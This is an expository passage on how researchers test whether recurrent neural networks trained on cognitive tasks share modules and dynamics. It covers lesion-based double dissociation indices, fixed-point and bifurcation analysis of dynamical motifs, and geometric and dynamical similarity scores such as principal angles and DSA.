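Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, give a reason to doubt that a tanh network contains the same modules as a softplus network, only "rotated" away from its units. They trained networks of 100 units with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activation. One of their tasks, much like Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2, required the network to judge either motion or colour, depending on a context input.

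A latent circuit was fitted to each network to find out how the network solved the task. A latent circuit is a recurrent network with only a few nodes. It must perform the same task as the larger network, and a linear mapping of its activity must reproduce the larger network's activity. For the ten best networks of each type, the latent circuits captured on average between 71% and 92% of the variance in activity.

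The circuits used two different mechanisms to ignore the irrelevant stimulus:

- **ReLU and sigmoid networks** inhibited it. The node for the current context suppressed the nodes that received the irrelevant stimulus, much as the rule inputs suppressed one group of units in the Ctx DM circuit described earlier.
- **Tanh networks** saturated it. The context input drove the nodes for the irrelevant stimulus close to +1 and those for the relevant stimulus close to −1, so that their effects on the output cancelled. A stimulus then pushed the relevant nodes up the steep part of the tanh curve and changed the output. The irrelevant nodes were already near their maximum, so further input had almost no effect.

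These mechanisms lead to different predictions for stimuli stronger than any in training. A strong enough irrelevant stimulus should overcome inhibition, but it should only push a saturated node further into saturation. As predicted, strong irrelevant stimuli in simulations biased the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of tanh networks.

A rotated copy of a network would respond to every input as the original does, so these tanh networks cannot be rotated copies of the ReLU networks. But each network learned only one task, so the experiment doesn't show how a tanh network divides 15 or 20 tasks into modules. It also doesn't show whether the relevant property is saturation or sign. Sigmoid units saturate but are never negative, and here they produced the same mechanism as ReLU units. In two other tasks, however, sigmoid networks often differed as much from ReLU networks as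 from tanh networks.

In tanh networks, a saturated node's constant activity balances another node's contribution to the output. Setting the saturated node's activity to zero removes this balance, which may add to the collateral damage that unit lesions cause.

### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues tested directly whether tasks can be separated in a tanh network. They re-describe the network's activity **h** in new coordinates **z** and divide these into three blocks:

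$$\mathbf{z} = Q\mathbf{h} = \left[\,\mathbf{z}_A,\ \mathbf{z}_B,\ \mathbf{z}_{res}\,\right]$$

The matrix Q defines the new coordinates. The block $\mathbf{z}_A$ is meant to contain the activity needed for task A, and $\mathbf{z}_B$ the activity needed for task B. The residual, $\mathbf{z}_{res}$, contains everything else, so the method does not have to assign all of the network's activity to the two tasks.

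The three levels of modularity differ in which matrices they allow.

| Level | Allowed matrices | What a block consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Permutations, which only reorder the units | A set of whole units |
| Orthogonal | Rotations, which preserve all distances and angles | A subspace at right angles to the other blocks |
| Linear | Invertible matrices with limited distortion | A subspace that can lie at an oblique angle to the others |

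The levels are nested because a permutation is a special case of an orthogonal matrix, which is a special case of an invertible one.

A two-unit example shows what the linear level adds. Suppose task A moves the state along (1, 0) and task B along (1, 1). These lines are 45° apart, so no rotation can place each on its own axis. Removing all activity along (1, 0) eliminates task A's signal but also half of task B's variance. If the state is (x, y), the coordinates x − y and y separate the tasks, because x − y is zero throughout task B and y is zero throughout task A. Setting x − y to zero and converting back to the original coordinates removes A's signal and leaves B's unchanged.

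This example also shows why the distortion needs a limit. Any two different lines can be separated in this way, however close they are, so without a limit researchers could call almost any two signals linearly separable. The condition number of a matrix is the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which it stretches any direction, and it is 1 for a rotation. Separating two lines 45° apart requires a condition number of at least 2.4, while separating lines 5° apart requires about 23.

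### How the method finds the subspaces

For each pair of tasks, Saha and colleagues record the network's activity and train Q together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$. Training minimises

$$L = L_{task}\big(f_A(\mathbf{z}_A), y^A\big) + L_{task}\big(f_B(\mathbf{z}_B), y^B\big) + \lambda L_{reg}$$

Here $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the correct outputs, $L_{task}$ is the error, and $L_{reg}$ keeps Q in or near the allowed family. The objective rewards each block for containing enough information to produce its own task's output, but it has no term that penalizes $\mathbf{z}_A$ for also containing information needed for task B.

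The pressure to separate the tasks comes from how the search starts and how the researchers choose its result. They first rank units by their fractional task variance (FTV) and start each block with units from a different end of the ranking. Every 100 rounds during the 2,000 rounds of training, they estimate how selectively each block affects its own task, and they keep the version with the best estimate, even if later training reduced the error further.

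A permutation is hard to optimise because each unit is either in a block or not. The researchers first train a soft version, in which each unit can be partly assigned to several positions, and then convert it into the nearest true permutation. For the linear level, they start from the rotation they have already found. These searches can get stuck on a poor solution, so a good separation may exist even when the score is low.

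### The double dissociation index

The test itself is a lesion in the new coordinates. At every time step, the researchers convert the network's activity to **z**, set one block to zero, convert the result back to the original units and let the network continue. They measure accuracy on 500 new trials of each task and calculate the double dissociation index (DDI):

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\Big(\min(\Delta_1^{sel}, \Delta_2^{sel}) - \max(\Delta_1^{col}, \Delta_2^{col}),\ 0\Big)$$

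The selective drops, $\Delta^{sel}$, are the accuracy losses on each task when its own block is removed, and the collateral drops, $\Delta^{col}$, are the losses on the other task. For example, suppose removing $\mathbf{z}_A$ lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on A and 10 on B, while removing $\mathbf{z}_B$ lowers it by 50 points on B and 5 on A. The DDI is the smaller selective drop minus the larger collateral drop, or 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. With this definition, one strong lesion cannot make up for a weak or unselective one.

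A DDI of zero can mean that neither lesion had an effect, that both ruined both tasks, or that one was selective and the other was not. Telling these cases apart requires the individual drops.

The highest possible DDI also depends on the task. A DDI of 1 requires accuracy to fall from 100% to zero, but a network that has lost the relevant information may still guess correctly. In DM 1, for example, a network that picked one of the two stimuli at random would be right about half the time, which would limit the DDI to about 0.5. If the network stopped responding, the limit would be close to 1.

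### Anti and DM 1

Saha and colleagues applied the method to Anti and DM 1, which they chose because they think the two tasks share no computation.

| Level | DDI with softplus | DDI with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned permutation | Between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, choosing whole units separates the tasks well. In the tanh network, the best set of units the method found barely separates them, but subspaces separate them clearly. This is causal evidence that a network can depend on separate parts for two tasks even if no group of units corresponds to those parts, as Driscoll and colleagues inferred from correlations.

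The table also suggests that the tanh and softplus networks differ by more than a rotation. If they differed only by a rotation, the orthogonal level should bring their scores together, but the tanh score rises to only about half of the softplus score. Even the linear score for tanh is below the whole-unit score for softplus. This fits Tolmachev and Engel's finding that the activation function changes the circuit itself. However, the two networks may also fail in different ways after a lesion, which would affect the DDI even if the tasks were equally separate in both.

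The linear scores are the highest that Saha and colleagues obtained across all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits they tried. The softplus score falls slightly from the orthogonal to the linear level, even though the linear search is more flexible and starts from the orthogonal solution. This can happen because the researchers choose the final version using an estimate of selectivity but compute the DDI by running the network on new trials. A difference of 0.03 between levels therefore means little.

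### Motion and colour

A stricter test uses two functions that are closely intertwined. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks, each with 256 units, on a task that Valerio Mante and colleagues introduced in 2013. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a context input indicates which to report.

Whole units and rotations gave a DDI near zero for every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. With linear maps, the DDI reached 0.277 at 15 dimensions and levelled off at about 15 to 20. The effects of removing each block, averaged over the ten networks, were:

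| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Without the motion subspace, the network performs close to chance on motion but still performs well on colour. Removing the colour subspace has the reverse effect. Applying the formula to these averages gives a DDI of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Chance accuracy in this task is 50%, so the DDI cannot be much higher than 0.37. The score is about three quarters of this maximum, so it may indicate a cleaner separation than the 0.47 for Anti and DM 1.

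The same networks also show that a network can represent a variable along a direction without depending on that direction. Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the single direction in state space that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. Each direction explained about three quarters of the variance in its variable, and the two were almost perpendicular. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network either did not use the information along these directions or could also get it elsewhere, whereas it needed something in the larger subspaces.

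### Could a flexible map create the separation?

A 256 × 256 matrix has 65,536 entries, so the search might separate any two tasks, regardless of how the network works. Saha and colleagues tested this in the motion and colour networks. For each learned map, they generated 100 random maps that stretched space by the same factors but in random directions. The random maps had an average DDI of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps. When they repeated the training with the correct answers shuffled, the average was 0.010.

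The random maps are a fairly easy comparison. A small subspace chosen at random from 256 dimensions probably contains little of the information used in either task, so removing it should do little harm. The shuffled answers are a stricter comparison because they keep the whole search procedure, but they also remove any reason for the blocks to contain useful information.

Real pairs of tasks with related computations are the most informative control. Saha and colleagues tested two such pairs and reported the highest DDI from any linear setting.

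| Pair | Expected relation | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti and DM 1 | No shared computation | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| DM 1 and Dly DM 1 | Dly DM 1 adds a memory to the same comparison | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| DM 1 and Ctx DM 1 | Ctx DM 1 adds the selection of one modality | 0.048 | 0.002 |

The search was equally flexible in all three cases but found a clear double dissociation only for the unrelated pair. This is good evidence that the result for Anti and DM 1 reflects how the network works.

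Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in image-recognition models. Rotations separated an image's content from its artistic style better than sets of units did, and linear maps usually did better still. As expected, the method failed to separate an image's exact content from the digit it showed, because the content determines the digit. For these models, they measured which images had similar representations instead of lesioning the subspaces, so the results are weaker evidence of what the models depend on.

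### Why the DDI does not measure overlap

The DDI depends on whether each task has a part of its own that it needs, and the size of the shared part does not enter the formula. The low scores for related tasks therefore do not by themselves show that the DDI falls as overlap rises.

Suppose each of two tasks needs 20 dimensions, and losing any of them ruins the task. In one network the tasks share 2 dimensions, and in another they share 18. In both networks, researchers could put the shared dimensions into the residual and each task's private dimensions into its own block. Removing a private block would then ruin one task and leave the other intact, so the DDI would be equally high in both networks, but the Jaccard index would be 2/38, or 5%, in the first and 18/22, or 82%, in the second.

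In the Ctx DM circuit of a trained network, groups 1 and 2 showed a double dissociation, but both tasks also depended on group 12. A high DDI for groups 1 and 2 would be correct, but it would not reveal this shared decision module. Anti and DM 1 might also share a late stage that prepares the response, because both tasks respond through the same output units. That stage could be in the residual without lowering the DDI.

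A low DDI is just as hard to convert into an amount of overlap. If Dly DM 1 uses everything that DM 1 uses plus a memory, no lesion can harm DM 1 without also harming Dly DM 1. The DDI should then be close to zero whether the memory takes up one dimension or a hundred.

### What is in the residual?

The residual is the natural place to look for a module that two tasks share. In the motion and colour networks, removing the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 percentage points. Saha and colleagues conclude that it contains or supports information that the two functions share, or copies of information also present in the other blocks. They leave open how the residual is organised.

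This result is hard to interpret because the residual is so large. The largest blocks tested for this task had 50 dimensions each, so the residual always had at least 156 of the 256 dimensions. Removing that much activity could harm both functions through a general disturbance, even if they did not share a specific module. Accuracy also stayed well above 50%, which shows that the two small subspaces can support part of the task on their own.

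One way to measure overlap would be to divide the residual into a shared block, $\mathbf{z}_{AB}$, and a remainder. Removing the shared block should harm both tasks, and removing the remainder should harm neither. If the two private blocks had 15 dimensions each and the shared block had 10, the tasks would share 10 of the 40 dimensions that either uses, or 25%. The shared block would need its own controls, such as random blocks of the same size, because harming two tasks at once is much easier than harming only one.

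This percentage would depend on the block sizes the researchers chose. They could look for the smallest blocks that produce the full effect, as the levelling-off at 15 to 20 dimensions suggests for motion and colour. They would also need to fix the limit on distortion in advance, because a looser limit could turn part of a shared block into two private ones.

Saha and colleagues have not yet extended the method to more than two functions, and extending it to a whole set of tasks would be harder. Each of the 190 pairs of tasks would have its own matrix Q, and the subspace found for Anti in a comparison with DM 1 might differ from the one found in a comparison with Dly Go. Finding a memory module that serves many tasks would require a single set of coordinates for all of them, with blocks for shared computations as well as for individual tasks.

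## How can one tell whether two tasks use the same dynamics?

A subspace describes where a network's activity lies, but not how that activity changes over time. Two tasks could use the same directions in state space but move the state along them differently. Driscoll and colleagues therefore compared the dynamics directly. They found the network's fixed points in each task period, gradually turned one task's input into another's, and checked whether the fixed points persisted.

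### One dynamical system for each task period

The input stays constant within each task period, so the next state of a noise-free network depends only on its current state. Each period is therefore a dynamical system with its own fixed points. According to *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, fixed-point analysis works for networks trained on the 15 tasks because the input changes only in steps.

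Driscoll and colleagues use "dynamical motif" to mean the dynamics that carry out a computation under a given input. A motif consists of a set of fixed points, which give it its structure, and the way nearby states move.

For example, in a network trained only on MemoryPro, the state settles during the context period at a stable fixed point in the centre of a ring of other fixed points. The stimulus gives the network a new set of fixed points, and the state moves toward one whose position depends on the stimulus direction. This movement is perpendicular to the output weights, so the network does not respond yet.

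When the stimulus disappears, the inputs are the same as in the context period, so the network has the same fixed points again. But the state now starts away from the centre and moves to the ring, where its position stores the direction. The central point and the ring therefore belong to one dynamical system, and the starting state determines which one the network uses.

### How to find the fixed points

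Running a network until it stops moving finds only stable fixed points. It cannot find saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. To find all kinds, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, searched for states at which the network barely moves. If **F**(**x**) is the velocity of the network at state **x**, they minimise

$$q(\mathbf{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\mathbf{F}(\mathbf{x})|^2$$

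This quantity, q, is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The search starts from many states that the network visits during the task and adjusts each state, keeping the weights fixed, until q stops falling.

Their two-variable example is

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \frac{x_1}{2} - x_2$$

The system has stable fixed points at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at (0, 0). A state that starts near the saddle usually ends up at one of the stable points, but minimising q from the same state can lead to the saddle.

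Sussillo and Barak also applied the method to a network of 1,000 units that stored three bits. From 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. To test whether the network used a saddle to switch between memories, they varied the strength of an input pulse. As they increased the strength, the state passed closer to the saddle and eventually crossed to the other memory.

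The search can also end at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. Driscoll and colleagues included points with q between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻³ and chose the range case by case to highlight the relevant dynamics. At q = 10⁻³, the state moves by about 0.045 in one time step, compared with about 0.00000004 at q = 10⁻¹⁵. Marraffa and colleagues object that such thresholds are subjective and that linear approximations around slow points are less reliable than those around true fixed points.

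### Stability and computation

To find out whether a fixed point attracts or repels nearby states, researchers replace the network's update with a linear approximation. If the state is a small distance δ**h** from the fixed point, its distance one step later is

$$\delta\mathbf{h}_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta\mathbf{h}_t, \qquad J = 0.8\,I + 0.2\,D\,W_{rec}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of each unit's activation function at the fixed point. Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of J by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue is real and between 0 and 1, and grows if it is real and above 1.

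Inputs can change the dynamics without changing the weights because they change the slopes in D. Suppose a single softplus unit excites itself with a weight of 4. At a fixed point where its total input is −2.2, the slope is 0.1 and the eigenvalue is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.88, so the point is stable. If a different external input puts the fixed point at a total input of 0, the slope is 0.5 and the eigenvalue is 1.2, so the point is unstable.

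Different combinations of stable and unstable directions suit different computations:

| Structure | Behaviour of nearby states | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Point attractor | They approach it from every direction | Prepare a standard starting state; two such points can store one of two categories |
| Ring attractor | They approach the ring but barely move along it | Store a direction |
| Plane attractor | They approach the plane but barely move within it | Store a direction and a strength |
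| Saddle at a decision boundary | They approach along most directions and leave along one or a few | Push the state toward one of two choices |

Storing a continuous value requires an eigenvalue very close to 1. An eigenvalue of 0.99 reduces a displacement to 45% of its size after 80 steps, while 0.999 preserves 92%.

Driscoll and colleagues summarise stability by the largest real part among the eigenvalues. This can miss instabilities, because stability in discrete time depends on the eigenvalues' absolute values. For example, the pair 0.8 ± 0.7i has a real part below 1 but an absolute value of 1.06, so the state spirals outward.

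### Blending the inputs of two tasks

A fixed point in task A and a fixed point in task B may lie close together by coincidence, or lie apart even though one would turn into the other if the input changed gradually. Driscoll and colleagues therefore blended the two inputs:

$$\mathbf{u}(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{u}_A + \alpha\,\mathbf{u}_B$$

They increased α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. When they compared the same task period with the same stimulus, only the rule inputs changed. A quarter of the way from MemoryPro to MemoryAnti (α = 0.25), for example, the MemoryPro input is 0.75 and the MemoryAnti input is 0.25, a combination the network never received in training.

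At each step, they:

1. searched for the fixed points under the blended input;
2. ran the network from the start of the context period to the end of the period of interest;
3. selected the fixed point closest to the final state, which they called the "relevant" one;
4. measured how far this point had moved since the previous step and calculated its stability.

If the relevant fixed point moves smoothly and keeps similar local dynamics, researchers conclude that the tasks share a motif. If it jumps or changes stability, they classify the motifs as distinct. This qualitative change in the fixed points is called a bifurcation.

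A system with one variable shows what a break looks like. Suppose

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s\,x - x^3 + u$$

where s and u are inputs. Task A sets s = 1 and u = −1, which gives one stable fixed point at x = −1.32. Task B sets s = 1 and u = 1, which gives one at x = 1.32. Blending the inputs raises u from −1 to 1. The stable point from task A climbs to −0.79 at α = 0.65 but no longer exists at α = 0.70, where the only fixed point is at 1.16. The tasks would therefore count as using different dynamics.

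### MemoryPro and MemoryAnti

In a 256-unit network trained on just these two tasks, the memory period showed the clearest sharing. The network had a ring of fixed points under both rules and at every blend between them, and the same was true in the response period. In both tasks, the state's position on the ring depended on the response direction, so a MemoryPro stimulus at 270° and a MemoryAnti stimulus at 90° led to the same part of the ring.

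During the stimulus period, however, the two tasks used different fixed points, although their sets of fixed points were similar. At every blend, the network had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. All three persisted as the rule changed, but the unstable point moved, so the same stimulus sent the state toward one stable point in MemoryPro and the other in MemoryAnti. A fixed point can therefore persist from one task to another without both tasks using it.

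*JEDI* (2026) provides further evidence for the memory structure with a different method. It fits a model to simulated activity from a multi-task network, then searches the fitted model for fixed points. For MemoryPro, it recovers a central fixed point and an approximate ring attractor.

### The category tasks

ReactCategoryPro and ReactCategoryAnti both require the network to classify the first stimulus and remember its category. In a 128-unit network trained on all 15 tasks, Driscoll and colleagues found that the network used the same two point attractors for both tasks during the memory period. The network stored which category it should respond to next and discarded the exact direction of the first stimulus.

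The tasks also shared dynamics while the first stimulus was on. The network's state started this period in nearby positions in the two tasks and followed similar paths. When the researchers blended the rules, a fixed point moved smoothly from its position in one task to its position in the other and stayed unstable throughout. Its unstable direction lined up with these paths and was roughly perpendicular to the boundary between the categories. The researchers concluded that both tasks use this point to push the state away from the boundary, toward one category or the other.

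They found that IntegrationModality1 and IntegrationModality2 share a memory structure in the same network. They describe it as a ring, although these tasks also require the network to remember the strength of the first stimulus. For the related pair ContextIntModality1 and ContextIntModality2, they describe a plane attractor, explaining that comparing strengths requires a plane instead of a ring. The name of a motif may therefore depend on which variables the researchers examine.

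### DelayAnti and ReactPro

DelayAnti requires a response away from the stimulus after a go signal, while ReactPro requires an immediate response toward it. During the stimulus period, both tasks have the same fixation input and can have the same stimulus, so any difference in the dynamics comes from the rule.

The two tasks began this period from distant states, and their activity occupied mostly separate subspaces. As the researchers blended the rules, the relevant fixed point jumped to a distant location, and its largest eigenvalue crossed the stability threshold of 1. They inferred that different stable fixed points controlled the two tasks.

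This comparison shows that the method does not find sharing between every pair of tasks in the same network. But it is an easy test, because the tasks differ in both the direction and the timing of the response. The break does not show which difference matters. Comparing DelayAnti with DelayPro and with ReactAnti would separate the effects of direction and timing.

### Large networks without noise

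Small networks might share motifs only because they have too few units for a separate mechanism for each task. To test this, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks that were nearly ten times larger and had no noise in their inputs or units. Removing noise should also free up capacity, since a noisy network may need several units to carry a signal that one noise-free unit could carry.

The large networks still shared motifs across tasks. The researchers infer that scarce resources do not explain the sharing, and suggest that it reflects the common subtasks in the training set, perhaps together with the way gradient descent learns. The exact arrangement of the fixed points varied between networks, but the networks consistently had fixed points that persisted across inputs and were often shared between tasks.

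The experiment shows that tasks can share motifs even when resources are plentiful. Network size may still affect how much they share, because a test for a shared ring would give the same result even if the large networks shared fewer of their other motifs. In the weight-mask experiments by Csordás and co-workers, networks too small to learn the problem well tended to share more weights.

### Another path may be smooth

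The straight line between two inputs is only one of many paths. In the one-variable example, raising u while s stays at 1 makes the stable point disappear. But we could first lower s to −1, then raise u from −1 to 1, and finally return s to 1. Throughout this route, the system has only one fixed point, which stays stable and moves smoothly from −1.32 to 1.32.

In a trained network, researchers could take a similar detour by changing other inputs along the way. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot examine every path, so a break does not prove that two motifs are distinct. A smooth path is stronger evidence, but a fixed point could disappear and a similar one could appear between two measurements taken 0.05 apart.

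The result can also differ between networks. The MemoryPro ring persisted between the memory and response inputs in the single-task network but not in the 15-task network of *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*. The test therefore supports sharing between these periods only in the single-task network.

To decide where to look for breaks, that study also measures how strongly small changes in the network's parameters would affect its activity at each blended input. In MemoryPro, this sensitivity peaked over the same range of fixation inputs in which the fixed points changed. The calculation is practical for all 15 tasks, but showing that tasks reuse a motif would still require analyzing each task's dynamics separately.

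### Fixed points can change while the mechanism survives

Even a real bifurcation may leave the structure that performs the computation intact. Marraffa and colleagues analysed a 100-unit network that judged one of two stimuli, depending on the context. As the strength of the relevant stimulus varied, fixed points appeared and disappeared. But the network made its decision by moving along a curve in state space that attracted nearby states, and this curve persisted throughout, changing shape smoothly. Tracking only the fixed points would therefore suggest a change of mechanism, even though the network kept using the same curve.

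The same problem affects ring memories, because they seldom consist of a continuous line of true fixed points. Marraffa and colleagues point out that tiny changes to a network would destroy such a line. But the two fixed points and slow paths they found in the MemoryPro ring survive small changes. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) describes similar rings, with alternating stable points and saddles, in networks trained on tasks such as tracking head direction. A change of input could add or remove a pair of these points and leave the ring intact, so the whole ring may be a better unit of comparison than any single point on it.

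### Which fixed point is relevant?

The 15-task network had up to hundreds of other fixed points that moved as the inputs changed, so Driscoll and colleagues needed a rule for choosing one. They usually chose the point closest to the final state, because the network is probably using a fixed point if its state moves toward it. For the category tasks, they chose the closest unstable point because it seemed more relevant to the decision. This choice did not affect the conclusion, since the tasks also shared the closest stable point.

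In other cases, the choice alone could create a break. Suppose the one-variable system starts at x = 0 for every blend. At α = 0.45, it moves to the stable point at −1.05, and at α = 0.55, it moves to the one at 1.05. The relevant point jumps by 2.1 because the state reaches a different stable point, even though both stable points exist at both blends. To distinguish this from a jump caused by a fixed point disappearing, researchers need to follow each fixed point separately.

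In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) identify the choice of fixed point as a general difficulty in this type of analysis and propose a model to address it. Another option is to track many states at once. *Global continuation as a complement to traditional continuation and bifurcation analysis* (2026) does this for all the stable states of an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training changes only a small part of the weights. But tracking only stable states would miss the unstable point that the category tasks share.

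### Computations without suitable fixed points

Some networks compute with a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state repeatedly follows. Driscoll and colleagues found none in their networks but note that limit cycles can be important in tasks that require precise timing. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* reports networks that settled into a limit cycle when a cue was off and moved to a fixed point when it was on. Selecting the fixed point nearest the final state would work poorly with the cue off, because the result could depend on where the state was on the loop when the period ended.

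Fixed points can still provide information about a cycle. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies. For each frequency, they found an unstable fixed point in the middle of the cycle. The linear approximation around that point predicted the frequency well, even though the network's state stayed far from it. Researchers could follow these central points from one input to another, but they would need a different way to select them.

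Two networks can also solve the same task with different kinds of dynamics. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes two networks with identical training settings and similar performance, one of which converged to approximate fixed points and the other to limit cycles. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports a network that solved a context-dependent task without its activity following slow or fixed points. The network had unstable fixed points but did not directly use them to remember the accumulated input.

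Driscoll and colleagues warn that their analysis may not capture tasks well when the input changes continuously, as in tracking a moving target. Each momentary input has its own fixed points, so the fixed points may move before the network's state can approach them.

### Similarity comes in degrees

The blending test gives a yes-or-no answer, but the dynamics of two tasks can be more or less alike. For pairs of tasks in the 15-task network, Driscoll and colleagues measured the distance between the network's states just before the stimulus and the angle between the states' first movements after it appeared. When tasks involved similar computations, the states tended to start closer together and move in more similar directions. The pairs varied continuously rather than forming two groups, one with shared dynamics and one without. The researchers also note that two tasks could have similar dynamics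 without sharing exactly the same fixed points.

The starting state matters partly because it determines how strongly units respond to a stimulus. A softplus unit has a slope of 0.5 when its total input is 0 and a slope of 0.047 when its total input is −3, so the same small stimulus changes its activity about ten times as much in the first case. In some networks, the rule input moved the state to a region where the relevant modality had a larger effect than the other. Tasks can therefore amplify or weaken the same signal to different degrees, and a test for shared fixed points would not measure this difference.

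Counting shared task periods gives only a rough measure of overlap. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti share fixed points in three of four periods (context, memory and response) but reach different ones in the stimulus period. The context and memory periods belong to the same dynamical system, however, so counting systems instead of periods gives an overlap of two out of three. Neither fraction measures how many units or directions in state space the tasks share.

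## How is the overlap of activity subspaces and of dynamics scored?

Geometric scores compare the subspaces that two tasks' activity occupies, and dynamical scores compare how the activity changes from one moment to the next. They are useful even for MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, because the ring of fixed points that these tasks share does not show how much of their activity lies along common directions or how closely the rest of their dynamics agree. Both kinds of score can detect sharing in networks whose units are not specialised, and neither requires a search for fixed points or a trained map like the one Saha and co-workers used.

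### Variance explained across tasks

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in state space along which activity varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. To compare two tasks, researchers find the first k components of task B's activity and measure how much of task A's variance lies along them:

$$V(A \mid B) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\left(P_B^{\top} C_A P_B\right)}{\mathrm{tr}\left(C_A\right)}$$

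Here $C_A$ is the covariance matrix of task A's activity, the columns of $P_B$ are task B's first k components, and tr (the trace) sums the variances along those components. Driscoll and colleagues calculated this score for every pair of task periods in their one-task and two-task networks, using two components and 1,024 stimulus conditions. They used it to show how much of the activity their plots captured, not to measure modules.

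The score depends on which task's components are used to explain the other's variance. Suppose task A moves the state along a line, and task B moves it equally in all directions within a plane that contains the line. Task B's two components explain 100% of task A's variance, but task A's single component explains only 50% of task B's. Reporting both scores shows when one task's activity lies inside the other's subspace.

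A score can also be low simply because task A's variance is spread over many directions. If it is spread evenly over ten, no two components can explain more than 20% of it, not even task A's own. It is therefore fairest to compare the score with the share of variance that task A's own first k components explain.

### Principal angles

The other common geometric score treats the two tasks symmetrically. It keeps m components for each task and compares the two m-dimensional subspaces through their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on up to m angles. The overlap is the mean squared cosine:

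$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The cosines are the singular values of $P_A^{\top}P_B$, so a computer can find all the angles in one step.

Suppose that task A's activity lies in the x–y plane of a three-dimensional state space. Task B's plane also contains the x axis, but its other axis is tilted 60° from y towards z. Then

$$P_A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad P_B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\\0&0.87\end{pmatrix}, \quad P_A^{\top}P_B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

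The principal angles are 0° and 60°, and the overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

The overlap of 0.625 is not the proportion of directions that the tasks share. The two planes share one direction and together span three dimensions, so their exact overlap is 1/3. Two planes in a four-dimensional space can also have an overlap of 0.625 without sharing any direction, if both principal angles are about 38°.

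The overlap of 0.625 in this example is slightly below chance, so it does not indicate a close relation between the tasks. Two random m-dimensional subspaces of an N-dimensional space have an expected overlap of m/N, which is 0.667 for planes in three dimensions. In a network of 256 units, two random planes would have an expected overlap of only 0.008.

Principal angles give every component the same weight, while the variance score gives more weight to directions with more activity. For example, the planes for tasks A and B might share one axis, with B's plane capturing a quarter of A's variance along A's other axis. If 90% of A's variance lies along the shared axis, B's plane explains 92.5% of A's total variance (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25). If only 10% lies along the shared axis, B's plane explains 32.5%. The principal angles are the same in both cases.

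Both scores also ignore where the activity is centred, because PCA first subtracts the mean. Two rings in parallel planes have an overlap of 1 however far apart they are. In a nonlinear network, the units may respond quite differently at the two locations, so activity in the two planes could follow different dynamics.

### One plane, two kinds of dynamics

Consider two tasks whose activity fills the same plane. In task A, the state rotates by 30° at each step. In task B, it shrinks towards the centre by 10% at each step without rotating. The two updates are

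$$A_A = \begin{pmatrix}0.87&-0.5\\0.5&0.87\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_B = \begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The subspace overlap is 1, although task A's dynamics could keep time or produce a rhythm and task B's could only lose stored information. Conversely, two tasks could both rotate the state by 30° per step but in perpendicular planes, which would give identical dynamics and an overlap of 0. Researchers therefore need both a geometric score and a dynamical one.

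The most widely used dynamical score is dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues designed it to compare different networks (*Beyond Geometry*, 2023). It has three steps.

1. **Delay embedding.** The method joins each state to a number of earlier states to make one long list of numbers.
2. **Linear fit.** It reduces these lists to r coordinates and finds the r × r matrix that best predicts the next set of coordinates from the current one.
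3. **Alignment.** It rotates or reflects one system's coordinates to bring the two matrices as close together as possible. The remaining difference is the distance:

$$d(A_A, A_B) = \min_{C \in O(r)} \left\| A_A - C A_B C^{-1} \right\|_F$$

Here O(r) is the set of all rotations and reflections in r dimensions, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the two tasks in one plane, the distance is 0.71 under every alignment, because rotations and reflections don't change uniform shrinking. For the two tasks that rotate in perpendicular planes, the distance is 0.

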